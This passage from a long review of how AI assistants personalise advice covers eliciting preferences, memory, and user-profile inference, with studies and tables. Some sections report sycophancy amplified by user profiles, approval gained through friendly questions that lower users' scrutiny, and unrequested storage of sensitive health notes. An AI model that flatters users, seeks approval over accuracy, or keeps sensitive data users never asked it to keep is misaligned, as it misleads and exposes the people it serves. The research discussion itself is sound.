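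The incentive to misreport can also return when the user and the provider want different things. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) argue that designers of recommender systems should treat users and the creators or sellers of content as self-interested parties who know things the system doesn't. They expect creators and sellers to behave more strategically than users. If an assistant recommends products, a seller may therefore have more reason than any user to misreport. Users have reasons to be cautious too. The nurse might hide how desperate she is to leave her job if she suspects that the provider will use this to sell her a training course.

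A provider with good intentions can create the same problem. Suppose an assistant avoids endorsing sudden decisions when a user shows signs of lost sleep. Once the programmer notices this, he can get the answer he wants at one in the morning by saying that he slept well. His report affects nobody else's assistant, but he still has a reason to lie, because the assistant would use the truth to resist his request. Letting him overrule the assistant openly, as Anderson and colleagues propose for their well-being mode, would protect him less that night but give him less reason to hide how he is sleeping.

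## Asking users and letting them set instructions

The nurse could tell an assistant in one sentence that she has a year's savings and an offer from a day clinic. Other people's ratings don't contain those facts, however many the developer collects, and her own clicks would at best be indirect evidence of them. User-supplied information (facts, instructions or answers from the user concerned) makes much of this inference unnecessary, but the assistant has to ask the right questions and the user has to be able to answer them.

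### The argument for local knowledge

The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central planners could never gather the knowledge they needed to run an economy. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which cargo ships are sailing half empty this week. It is scattered among many people and changes from day to day. It is also hard to summarize in statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a specific decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to "the man on the spot".

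Much of this also applies to assistants. A reward model that receives only the words "Should I quit?" cannot distinguish the nurse from the programmer. The day clinic may also have made the nurse an offer last Tuesday, months after the developer finished training the model.

The analogy has limits, though. Hayek wanted to explain how prices coordinate the plans of millions of people, and an assistant's users have nothing like a price to coordinate them. Hayek also allowed that other people can use local knowledge if whoever holds it actively cooperates. An assistant can easily get that cooperation in conversation, so it doesn't have to decide from a distance. He also assumed that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them. The programmer knows his bank balance better than any developer does, but he may be wrong about what he will regret.

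Hayek added that the man on the spot also needs information from outside. Other users' data can give an assistant some of this information in the form of a starting guess. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how good that guess can be. Their method, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of that person's profile. In the table, an answer written without any knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of them scores 100. The ranges cover four sets of medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems.

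| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 18–31 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72–82 |
| Same small model, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 5 | 55–76 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87 |

Using other people's average preferences without asking any questions worked far better than having an untrained model ask five. CAPE's questions then added four to six points. This is good evidence against discarding aggregated data altogether, but the test probably favours such data. The users were simulated, with generated personalities, so their preferences may go together more neatly than real people's do. The profiles also describe how people like to have things explained, rather than personal circumstances such as whether the nurse has savings, which an average of other users could not show.

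### Choosing a question

An assistant can choose questions by holding several hypotheses about the user, each with a probability, and estimating how much the reply would improve its answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question $a$ in a form that simplifies to

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

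where $o$ is the user's reply, $y$ is the assistant's answer and $U$ is the benefit to the user. The first term is the expected benefit of the best answer after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected benefit of the best answer without it.

Suppose other users' data suggest that 30 per cent of people who ask about quitting could live on their savings for six months, and that the benefits are as follows:

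| Answer | User has savings (30%) | User has none (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in notice now | 6 | −10 | −5.2 |
| Find another job first | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |

Without asking, the assistant should advise finding another job first, for an average benefit of 3.4. If it asks about savings and everyone replies truthfully, it can give each person the better advice, and the average rises to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6. Asking adds 1.2, so the assistant should ask if having to answer reduces the user's benefit by less than that.

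The value of asking depends heavily on how reliable the replies are. If one reply in ten is wrong, perhaps because people forget a debt, the average falls to 3.5 and the question adds only 0.1. Telling someone without savings to resign does so much harm that a few mistakes cancel nearly all the benefit of asking.

The assistant should stop asking questions when no further reply would change its answer. If caution is best at any age for a user with no savings, asking that user's age would reveal more about them but wouldn't improve the advice. But an assistant that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon. For example, quitting a job might be wise only for people who have both savings and another offer, so learning just one of those facts wouldn't change the answer, but learning both could.

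Boutilier and colleagues list mental effort, intrusiveness and delay among the drawbacks of asking users a question. They add that users have to believe their replies will be useful. Someone who wanted sympathy may find a question about savings intrusive, even if the assistant calculates that it is worth asking.

CAPE uses a simpler criterion and picks the question it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the user. In one example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work. One likes a conversational tone and the other rejects it, so CAPE next asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions. It finds all six of their preferences with five questions each, while the model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one. Across the whole test, though, five chosen questions did only about as well as six random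 ones. Most of CAPE's advantage came from having learned how preferences correlate among other users.

### Who benefits from being asked

The value of a question is an average over users, which can hide large differences between them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan study this in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), using a model in which users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each user has yes-or-no preferences, and each preference has some chance of differing from the group's usual one. The assistant asks about some of them and guesses the rest. In the model, a question burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does.

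With ten preferences and a 10 per cent chance of departing from the group, the average scores out of 10 are:

| Population | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, average user | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10%, average user | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10%, user in the majority | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10%, user in the minority | 1.0 | 7.4 |

One question is clearly worthwhile when the groups are equal, but when one group has 90 per cent of users, an assistant that maximises average satisfaction asks nothing and gives everybody what the majority likes. Users in the minority then get almost nothing they want, although one question would have raised their score from 1 to 7.4. The users served worst by aggregated data therefore have the most to gain from a question, but a developer who looks only at average satisfaction may decide not to include it.

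Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. When each question reduced utility by 0.3 of the value of a correct guess, average utility was highest with four questions. Giving more weight to the worst-off users raised the best number to nine and then ten. In the theoretical model, the best number can fall again if the developer cares about almost nothing except the worst outcome. Their model assumes each question reduces every user's utility by the same amount, so it doesn't cover cases where the people with the most unusual needs also have the least patience.

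### Designing comparisons

An assistant can also show a user several options and ask which is best. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, helps to choose the options. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely the user's weights could be estimated from the choices they are expected to make. If two responses differ by $d$ on one quality and the user has a probability $p$ of choosing the first, the information about the weight on that quality is $p(1-p)d^2$. With $d = 2$, an evenly balanced choice provides 1 unit and a choice that goes one way 98 per cent of the time provides about 0.08. The most useful options therefore differ a lot without making the choice obvious.

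The assistant can't calculate $p$ before it knows the user's weights, so Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, start by treating every option as equally likely to be chosen. They tested their method on image generation. GPT-4.1-mini played users who each wanted one of ten styles, and it chose among four images at each step. The method correctly predicted about 60 per cent of new choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and did about as well with 60 choices to learn from as with 300. Randomly selected images gave worse predictions when there were fewer choices to learn from.

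Sixty choices is still a lot to ask of a user. The simulated users were also working from short descriptions such as "futuristic style with advanced technologies", and a real person who could describe their preference that way would save time by typing it.

### Open-ended questions

Language models made it practical to ask for such descriptions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, a method in which the model writes its own questions and adapts them to the person's answers. In a study of 388 participants, GPT-4 questioned those assigned to this method for five minutes. The topics were which articles participants would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked either open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about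 invented examples, then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

In six of ten comparisons, these predictions were better than those based on a paragraph that participants wrote about their own preferences. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph on every topic, although the groups were too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. For articles, open-ended questions worked significantly better than having people label examples.

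The email task shows why a written description can fail. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when based on people's own paragraphs than when it had no information about their preferences, though the difference may be noise. People seem to recognise what they want in a particular case more easily than they can state a rule for it. The study measured only whether GPT-4 could predict people's judgments, not whether acting on them would help anyone.

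### Training assistants to ask

Models do not reliably ask good questions unless developers train them to. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 leading models that could ask simulated users up to five questions before answering. The models asked 1.42 questions on average, and 29 per cent of their personalised answers suited the user worse than a generic answer would have. Most models stopped well before the benefit of asking levelled off, which happened after three to five questions. Trying to personalise also lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.5 per cent. Newer models may ask more questions.

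Pranav M R and colleagues train a model to ask questions by hiding information from it. They take a detailed description of an image, remove some details and rewrite the rest as a short request. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes instructions for the image generator. Its reward is the share of the missing details that it recovers. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. This is better evidence than a simulation, but each user could compare the result with a correct answer, while the nurse has no such reference for judging the advice.

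An assistant also has to learn when not to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model, CIGAsk, on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for "the operating loss" when the table has figures for two years. Training rewards CIGAsk for correct answers and for each clarifying question whose reply makes the correct answer more probable, according to a separate, fixed model. It also rewards asking about ambiguous requests, and penalizes failing to ask about them or asking about clear ones.

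| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Ordinary training on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

Always asking gave worse results than never asking. CIGAsk did best, but ordinary training, without any questions, accounts for over half of its gain over answering directly. Most of CIGAsk's questions were also unnecessary. About 16 per cent of the requests were ambiguous, so in every hundred requests it would ask questions on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

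*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in software work. After its first round of training, a model often asked about details already in the task description, and relied on generic templates. Further training targeted both faults. If an assistant asked the nurse her occupation just after she had told it, she would have good reason to doubt that its other questions were worth answering.

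### Standing instructions and settings

Users can also supply information without being asked, by writing a standing instruction once that the assistant then receives with every new conversation. ChatGPT has had a box for custom instructions since 2023, and Claude and Gemini have similar settings. ChatGPT users can also choose a preset personality, an option OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update.

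These controls have a real advantage over a personalised reward model, because users can read what they wrote and change it. They can also record a considered preference. On a calm afternoon, the programmer could write: "If I bring up a big decision late at night, ask me about money first." No usage record would show that he wanted this. (He could also ask for an assistant that always takes his side, as many people do when offered the choice.)

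The benefit depends on people writing such notes. Most users of assistants never rate an answer, so it is unlikely that most of them write careful instructions. Those who do may not describe themselves well, as the email task suggests. In PRISM-X, people chose an assistant that had a written description of them less often than the same model without one. Neither study tested a commercial product's settings, but both give reason to doubt that a short written profile reliably improves answers.

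A standing instruction also applies in situations the user never meant it for. Li, Bose and colleagues give the example of a student who wants technical language while revising for a medical exam and plain language in a medical emergency. An instruction to "be technical" would suit her only while she is revising. The facts users write down also go out of date. If the nurse writes that she works nights and then moves to the day clinic, the assistant will keep planning around night shifts until she remembers to correct the note. Hayek's point about changing circumstances applies to what users write about themselves as well as to a planner's statistics.

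Assistants may also fail to follow users' written instructions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which users' most frequent complaint was that the assistant broke a requirement they had stated.

### How questions affect the user

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people notice such failures after an assistant has asked them questions. In their experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week and wanted to install it themselves might get one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

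| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked less and accepted more mistakes. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the responses they received followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's followed preferences picked at random. But they also pointed out only 23 per cent of the errors in the parts they had been asked about, compared with 37 per cent of errors elsewhere.

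This creates a problem for developers who judge an assistant's questions by users' approval. Asking a couple of friendly questions could raise the assistant's ratings and lead users to accept more of its answers, even wrong ones. If it asked the programmer how he prefers to get advice and then told him to resign, he might examine that advice less closely than if it had asked nothing.

Questions can also shape people's answers, since people often form an opinion only when somebody asks for it. An assistant that asks a user about their job, "Do you want to stay or leave?", omits the option of taking a month off. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing people GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift in their later judgments. This is mildly reassuring, but the conversations were short and most of the topics had little to do with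 participants' own lives.

Users often find it easier to answer questions about what they want to achieve than about how to achieve it. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, a customer may not know which technical features a camera should have, but can say that it's for photographing children playing sport. The nurse may not know whether she wants a day clinic, an agency contract or a different career, but she can say that she wants to sleep at night. The assistant can then use what it knows about other people's jobs to work out which options would let her do that.

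Asking users what they want helps less when the goal itself is in doubt. The programmer may sincerely say that he wants to quit tomorrow and never think about the job again. That is accurate, up-to-date local information, but he could still lose his home if the assistant follows it. Asking him again would only produce the same answer. A more useful question is how many months' rent he has, which he can answer without defending his plan. He might lie, or he might check his bank balance for the first time in weeks and change his mind before the assistant gives any advice.

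## Inferring needs from a user's own history and files

The nurse may already have told the assistant what it needs to know. Suppose that in March she asked it to compare savings accounts and mentioned how much she had, and in May she asked it to polish an email to a day clinic about a start date. In June she says in a new conversation that she can't stand her job any more. If the assistant could draw on the two earlier conversations, it would not have to guess what she needs from other people's ratings, or ask her about money.

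Because this information comes from the nurse herself, it lets a model rely less on patterns across the population. The model still has to work out what an old remark about savings means for today's question, and it does so partly from what it has learned about other people.

### How memory works

An assistant can retain information about a user without changing its underlying model. The provider's software saves text outside the model and adds some of it to later conversations, where the model processes it with the new message, much as it would a standing instruction.

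The first step is extraction, in which a model picks out what seems worth keeping and usually writes it as a short note. ChatGPT does this with an internal tool called "bio". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) traced the tool's entries in people's exported data. A note can easily omit the detail that matters. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests for this with pairs of histories that differ in one respect, such as whether a user bought something for themselves or as a gift. The model that answers later receives only the note, so if the note reads "bought jasmine tea", the model can't determine whether the user likes tea. Other tests vary whether a preference applies only in certain company, and whether the user has since withdrawn it.

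Providers and researchers store this material in several ways, which *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) compares. The simplest is to keep every conversation and give the model all of them each time. Other systems keep the conversations but retrieve only the relevant passages. Mem0 stores separate facts, Zep links facts in a graph that records when each was true, and Letta lets the model manage its own notes. Storage goes wrong when a system keeps an outdated note alongside a new one. After the nurse changes jobs, for example, her file might contain both "works nights" and "works at a day clinic".

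Unless the model reads every note, the software then has to retrieve the right ones, usually by looking for text that resembles the new message. The nurse's complaint about her job has little in common with a conversation about interest rates, so a search could easily miss the note about her savings.

Finally, the model can rely too little or too much on what it retrieves. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines what happens when memory contains a preference for short answers. With neutral memory, models left a critical item out of 4 to 16 per cent of their answers. The stored preference led to further omissions, and 78 to 96 per cent of these came with no hint that anything was missing when the user had stated the preference, compared with 75 to 94 per cent when the model had inferred it. If the nurse once asked for brief answers because she was busy on a ward, she might now get brief advice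 about resigning that leaves out her notice period.

Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that user profiles generally increased excessive agreement more than other kinds of context, with an increase of 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may behave differently. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models and found that 44 per cent had largely disappeared, including six of eleven about sycophancy and deception. But models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers was one of the few effects that had grown stronger.

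### Remembering a fact and acting on it

When an assistant ignores something a user once said, it may have lost the information or not applied it. Feng and colleagues distinguish these cases by testing each preference twice. In their main example, a simulated user has hay fever. For the "know" test, the researchers ask the assistant whether the user has any seasonal allergies. For the "act" test, they ask it in a separate session to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The assistant passes the "act" test only if its answer takes the allergy into account better than the same model's answer without memory.

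Both tests covered 1,000 preferences and 16 systems, and users revealed their preferences in different ways. Some stated the preference outright, while others mentioned it in passing, such as in a request for help with an email that mentioned sneezing and meeting in a tea house instead of the park. Others never named it but talked at length about related things, such as watery eyes on windy days and tablets that don't cause drowsiness.

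| System | Recalled: stated outright | Recalled: mentioned in passing | Recalled: implied | Share of recalled preferences acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 84% | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 98% | 31% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99% | 37% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56% | 81% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 99% | 49% | 80% | about two-thirds |

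The nurse's savings fall into the second group because she mentioned them while asking about something else. Even the best systems recalled only about half of such preferences, and they acted on around half to two-thirds of those. Because most people use assistants for jobs like polishing emails, much of what they reveal about themselves probably comes up in passing.

Mem0 more than tripled the share of recalled preferences that a weak model acted on, which is encouraging. Such a model seems to apply a short list of facts more easily than a long transcript. But all the dedicated memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, so the table is weak evidence of what they would add to a current model. The systems were also least likely to act on preferences related to health and therapy, where a mistake can do the most harm.

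*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points to a similar weakness in how models write. Eight models were good at choosing a prepared response that suited how certain the user's preference was. When they wrote their own responses, they tended to apply the old preference whether it was firm, doubtful or out of date. The gap between choosing and writing exceeded 35 per cent for doubtful and outdated preferences. A model can therefore pass a multiple-choice test of personalisation and still write answers that suit users poorly.

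### When the user's life has changed

People rarely say that their preferences have changed. They mention a new job or a diagnosis and expect others to infer the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with probing questions. After becoming a chief executive, she starts to prefer direct frameworks but never mentions the change in preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick the response that suits her now.

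The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, each with six months of conversations. Every question has five possible responses, and where a preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, about 9 per cent of the candidates. Under a looser selection rule, average accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

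All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated response 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if errors were random, so most of the difficulty is unrelated to preferences changing.

In a smaller experiment that better isolates the problem, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for each of 200 questions. The models scored 27 and 58 per cent respectively, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models had the relevant evidence but did not infer the change from it.

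Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52 per cent with the full history to between 40 and 43 per cent with search. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent. Someone who talks about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for text about discussion styles misses that conversation.

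A later study found a much larger failure, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a post on a blog written by an AI. The study tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were almost always right when users said outright that a preference had changed. When only a life event implied the change, they were right 2.2 to 13.3 per cent of the time, while people given the same questions scored 93.3 per cent. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely than the others to choose the matching answer.

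Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were following a rule, probably that an explicit statement outranks an implication. The wording of the task seems to have encouraged this. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, though models then began to override preferences that users had explicitly stated. The scores of 2.2 to 13.3 per cent came from the evaluation framing and may badly underestimate how accurate models are in everyday use.

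An assistant also has good reason to be slow to revise its record of a user's preferences. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. Of 470 events with complete ratings, only 17.5 per cent were followed by a large change, so an assistant that kept to the old preferences after every event would usually have been right. The researchers counted a change as large if two to five of the six preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those moves may reflect inconsistent answers.

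Most of these planned experiences were presumably smaller than a change of career. Some changes in a user's needs follow almost logically from a new job. Once the nurse works days, for example, she has no use for meal plans built around night shifts. It is much harder to infer from her new job whether she still wants blunt advice, so the assistant would do better to ask about that kind of preference.

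### A test in which stereotypes don't help

A model can seem to understand a user when it is only applying a stereotype, such as "cheerful people like cheerful answers". Model judges make this harder to detect. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A model judge rated the result more than twice as highly for personalisation as an ordinary response.

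The Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark assigns preferences at random. Each simulated user writes in a recognisable way, such as enthusiastically or drily, and a hidden table links these traits to the style of answer the user wants. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another. A method can learn the table only from the feedback of 4,000 training users, and must then apply it to 1,000 new users after reading a short conversation history for each.

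The random table also cancels the judge's bias. Suppose a judge gives every answer 8 points for persuasiveness, whatever it contains. Those points raise the score for users who want persuasive answers and lower it equally for users who want the opposite, so their effect averages zero over many runs. Any assistant that ignores the history will also average zero, so a reliably positive score must come from inferring something about the user.

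The most successful method, routing, predicts each user's strongest preference from their history and adds it to the prompt as an instruction such as "be persuasive". On the larger of two models, its answers beat the unpersonalised ones for about 64 per cent of users, excluding ties. Looking up similar users and copying what they liked gave less than a quarter of that improvement, and didn't help the smaller model. Encoding the history as a learned vector made no significant difference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) likewise found that stating a user's estimated preferences in the prompt worked about as well as choosing among different models' responses for that user.

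APM shows how aggregated feedback and a user's own history can work together. A method can learn from the history how the user writes, then use other people's feedback to infer what people who write that way tend to like. But in APM's simulation, everyone with the same traits has the same preferences. Two real people who write equally enthusiastic messages may want different answers, and a method that scored perfectly on APM would treat them alike.

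### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these tests use simulated users, because nobody can look up what a real person prefers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the use of simulated users matters. The team built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports for scientists. It infers a profile of the user from papers they select, suggests ways to tailor the report, and then writes it. Users can edit both the profile and the suggestions.

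They first evaluated it in the usual way, with simulated users and a model as judge, and it did very well. Depending on the model that wrote the suggestions, the judge preferred the personalised ones to generic ones in 91 to 95 per cent of comparisons. In a pilot with five real users, people liked about 60 per cent of each kind. (All five did prefer the personalised reports as a whole.)

The researchers then interviewed 21 users for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. Participants found 73 per cent of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory, but the interviews revealed nine kinds of error that the automated evaluation had missed. Some profiles overstated what the user knew. Others applied something true of a few papers to all of the user's work. Some suggestions suited the user's interests but strayed from the user's question.

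Balepur and colleagues next gave model judges examples from the interviews and asked them to predict whether users had been satisfied. The judges never beat a majority-class guess, which always gives the most common answer. If users are satisfied with 73 of 100 outputs, always guessing "satisfied" is right 73 times. A judge that catches 14 of the 27 bad outputs but wrongly rejects 20 good ones is right only 67 times. So the judges may have picked up something about what users disliked, but not enough to replace asking users directly.

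This is probably because a simulated user is just a description, and the judge checks whether the output fits it. A real scientist can reject a report that fits their profile because they have become curious about something new. Similarly, in PRISM-X, a model playing the participants reproduced their overall ranking of assistants but did not reliably predict individual preferences.

Failures with simulated users are more likely than successes to carry over to real people. If a model forgets a simulated user's allergy when it plans a picnic, it will probably forget a real person's too, since real histories are longer and messier. CAPE's five questions and CODuel's 24 clicks worked on users whose tastes a model had generated, and it's uncertain how much of the benefit would remain with real people. Researchers seldom check this. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 personalisation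 papers from a leading 2025 conference had run studies with real end users.

The study's sample was small and included only researchers. Its judges were models from around 2025, and most of the findings about model judges that Queen and Zou retested had weakened or no longer held. Current judges may predict people's satisfaction better, but a developer could find out only by collecting more ratings from real people.

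### Records that only the user can combine

Memory covers what the nurse has told one provider. Her savings are in her bank's records, her job offer is in her email, and her sleep data may be on her watch. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) that only the user can bring these together. Companies have little reason to share data with competitors, the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms combine data even between their own services, and no company's records show why someone bought a laptop. But users can download their data from many services, and in the EU they have a legal right to do so. Until recently few people could do much with gigabytes of exported files, but a language-model agent on their own computer can now read them.

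*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a Google tool from March 2026 that lets people paste another assistant's memories into Gemini. This saves users from explaining everything again, but they carry over the first assistant's interpretation of them, including its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested the larger idea with 15 people. An agent read a year of each person's records, then tried to pick out their Amazon purchases for the next three months from a list that also contained 40 decoys.

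| Records available to the agent | At least one real purchase in its top five | Share of real purchases in its top five |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon only | 86.6% | 60.1% |
| Amazon, Google and YouTube | 90.0% | 63.9% |

The extra records helped a little, and the difference was statistically significant. But the 351 test cases came from only 15 people, and successive cases shared most of the same year's data, so they provide less independent evidence than 351 unrelated cases would. The baseline was also the same agent with less data, rather than Amazon's own recommender, which can learn from millions of other customers.

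Other work suggests that those customers' data remain useful. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 people's past Amazon or Goodreads reviews and asked it to rank new items. It did about as well as a conventional recommender trained on roughly a million user-item interactions. A review explains why someone liked a book, and those reasons apply to many other books, whereas a purchase records only one choice. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. But in *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Agah (2026) found that model-written profiles worked better for viewers of a streaming service who were exploring something new, while a simpler aggregate profile worked better for the roughly four-fifths with settled habits.

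Predicting purchases also runs into the inversion problem, since even a perfect forecast of the programmer's late-night spending wouldn't show whether he was glad of it. But his files record his circumstances as well as his behaviour. The agent can use a bank statement and a tenancy agreement to work out how many months he could pay rent after resigning, without having to infer his preferences. For advice on quitting, this seems the most promising use of a user's own files, and the Amazon test doesn't measure it.

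Users must trust such an agent a great deal. Wang and colleagues' participants kept their raw data on their own machines and removed identifying details before the agent processed it. Without these precautions, a company that runs the agent on its servers would also receive the users' bank statements.

### Notes that users did not ask for

Dash and colleagues (February 2026) provide the best evidence of what assistants store. They analysed 2,050 memory entries from 65 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Another 15 participants had no memory entries.

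Only 4 per cent of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers searched for requests using words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some phrased differently, but the true share is probably still small. ChatGPT created the rest because it judged the information useful, which OpenAI's published policy allows.

About 28 per cent of entries contained legally defined personal data, and 7 per cent contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Under the same policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet its memory contained health information about 35 per cent of participants. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did most of the classification and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 per cent of the time.

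Just over half of the entries described the user's mind, usually a desire or goal. One recorded that a user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. If the assistant had stored that entry about the nurse before she asked about quitting, it might treat her hesitation as fear and encourage her to be brave, although she may be hesitating because of her pension.

Most entries had some basis in what people had written. A model classified 77 per cent as restating or paraphrasing the user's words and another 14 per cent as following logically from them. The remaining 9 per cent had weak support or none, although in some of those cases the user had uploaded a file that the model had no access to. The paper also reports that 84 per cent of entries overlap directly with users' own text, but this result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure counts how many of an entry's words appear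 anywhere in the user's history. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, but that person may have been making a playlist for a friend.

An entry can also mislead even if it accurately reflects the conversation. "Wants to quit" would accurately record what the programmer typed on his worst evening of the year, but in a later conversation the assistant could mistake it for a settled goal.

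Users can read and delete their entries, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) rightly notes that the study doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules or denied anyone control. That doesn't settle whether users have meaningfully consented. Someone who mentions an illness to get diet advice has agreed to let the assistant use that fact in its answer, but not necessarily to a permanent note, or to a conclusion about their character that they never expressed and may not know exists.

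People react very differently to such inferences. In the pilot of MyScholarQA, one scientist said the profile captured thoughts they had not yet put into words, and another wanted to know how the tool had reached its conclusions. Tech Times UK quotes a social media post that called the results of the ChatGPT study terrifying. The scientists chose which papers the tool read and saw the profile before the tool used it, which may explain much of the difference. Professional interests are also less sensitive than fears about one's career.

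Dash and colleagues propose warning users when a message reveals something sensitive and offering a version that doesn't. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, more than 94 per cent of the rewritten messages could no longer be tied to the user's own life. This protects privacy but removes the information needed to personalise an answer, so the user would get general advice about cannabis, based on what helps most people.

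### Whether correcting a profile helps

Letting users inspect and edit what an assistant has inferred about them seems a clear improvement, but the studies described here support it only indirectly. In HorizonBench, one sentence stating a change helped models more than any search or memory system did, and a user's correction provides that kind of sentence. If the nurse replaced "works nights" with "works days since July, and sleeps much better", the assistant wouldn't have to infer the change, which models often fail to do. The most direct test would randomly assign some people to correct their profiles and compare the answers they later receive with everyone else's.

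A correct profile doesn't guarantee a suitable answer, because models use only part of what they retrieve. If a user withdraws a preference and the software adds a new note without deleting the old one, a later search may return only the old one. People can also correct only the errors they notice. A list of two hundred short entries, most of them true, is tedious to check, and the nurse would have little reason to look until an answer seemed odd.

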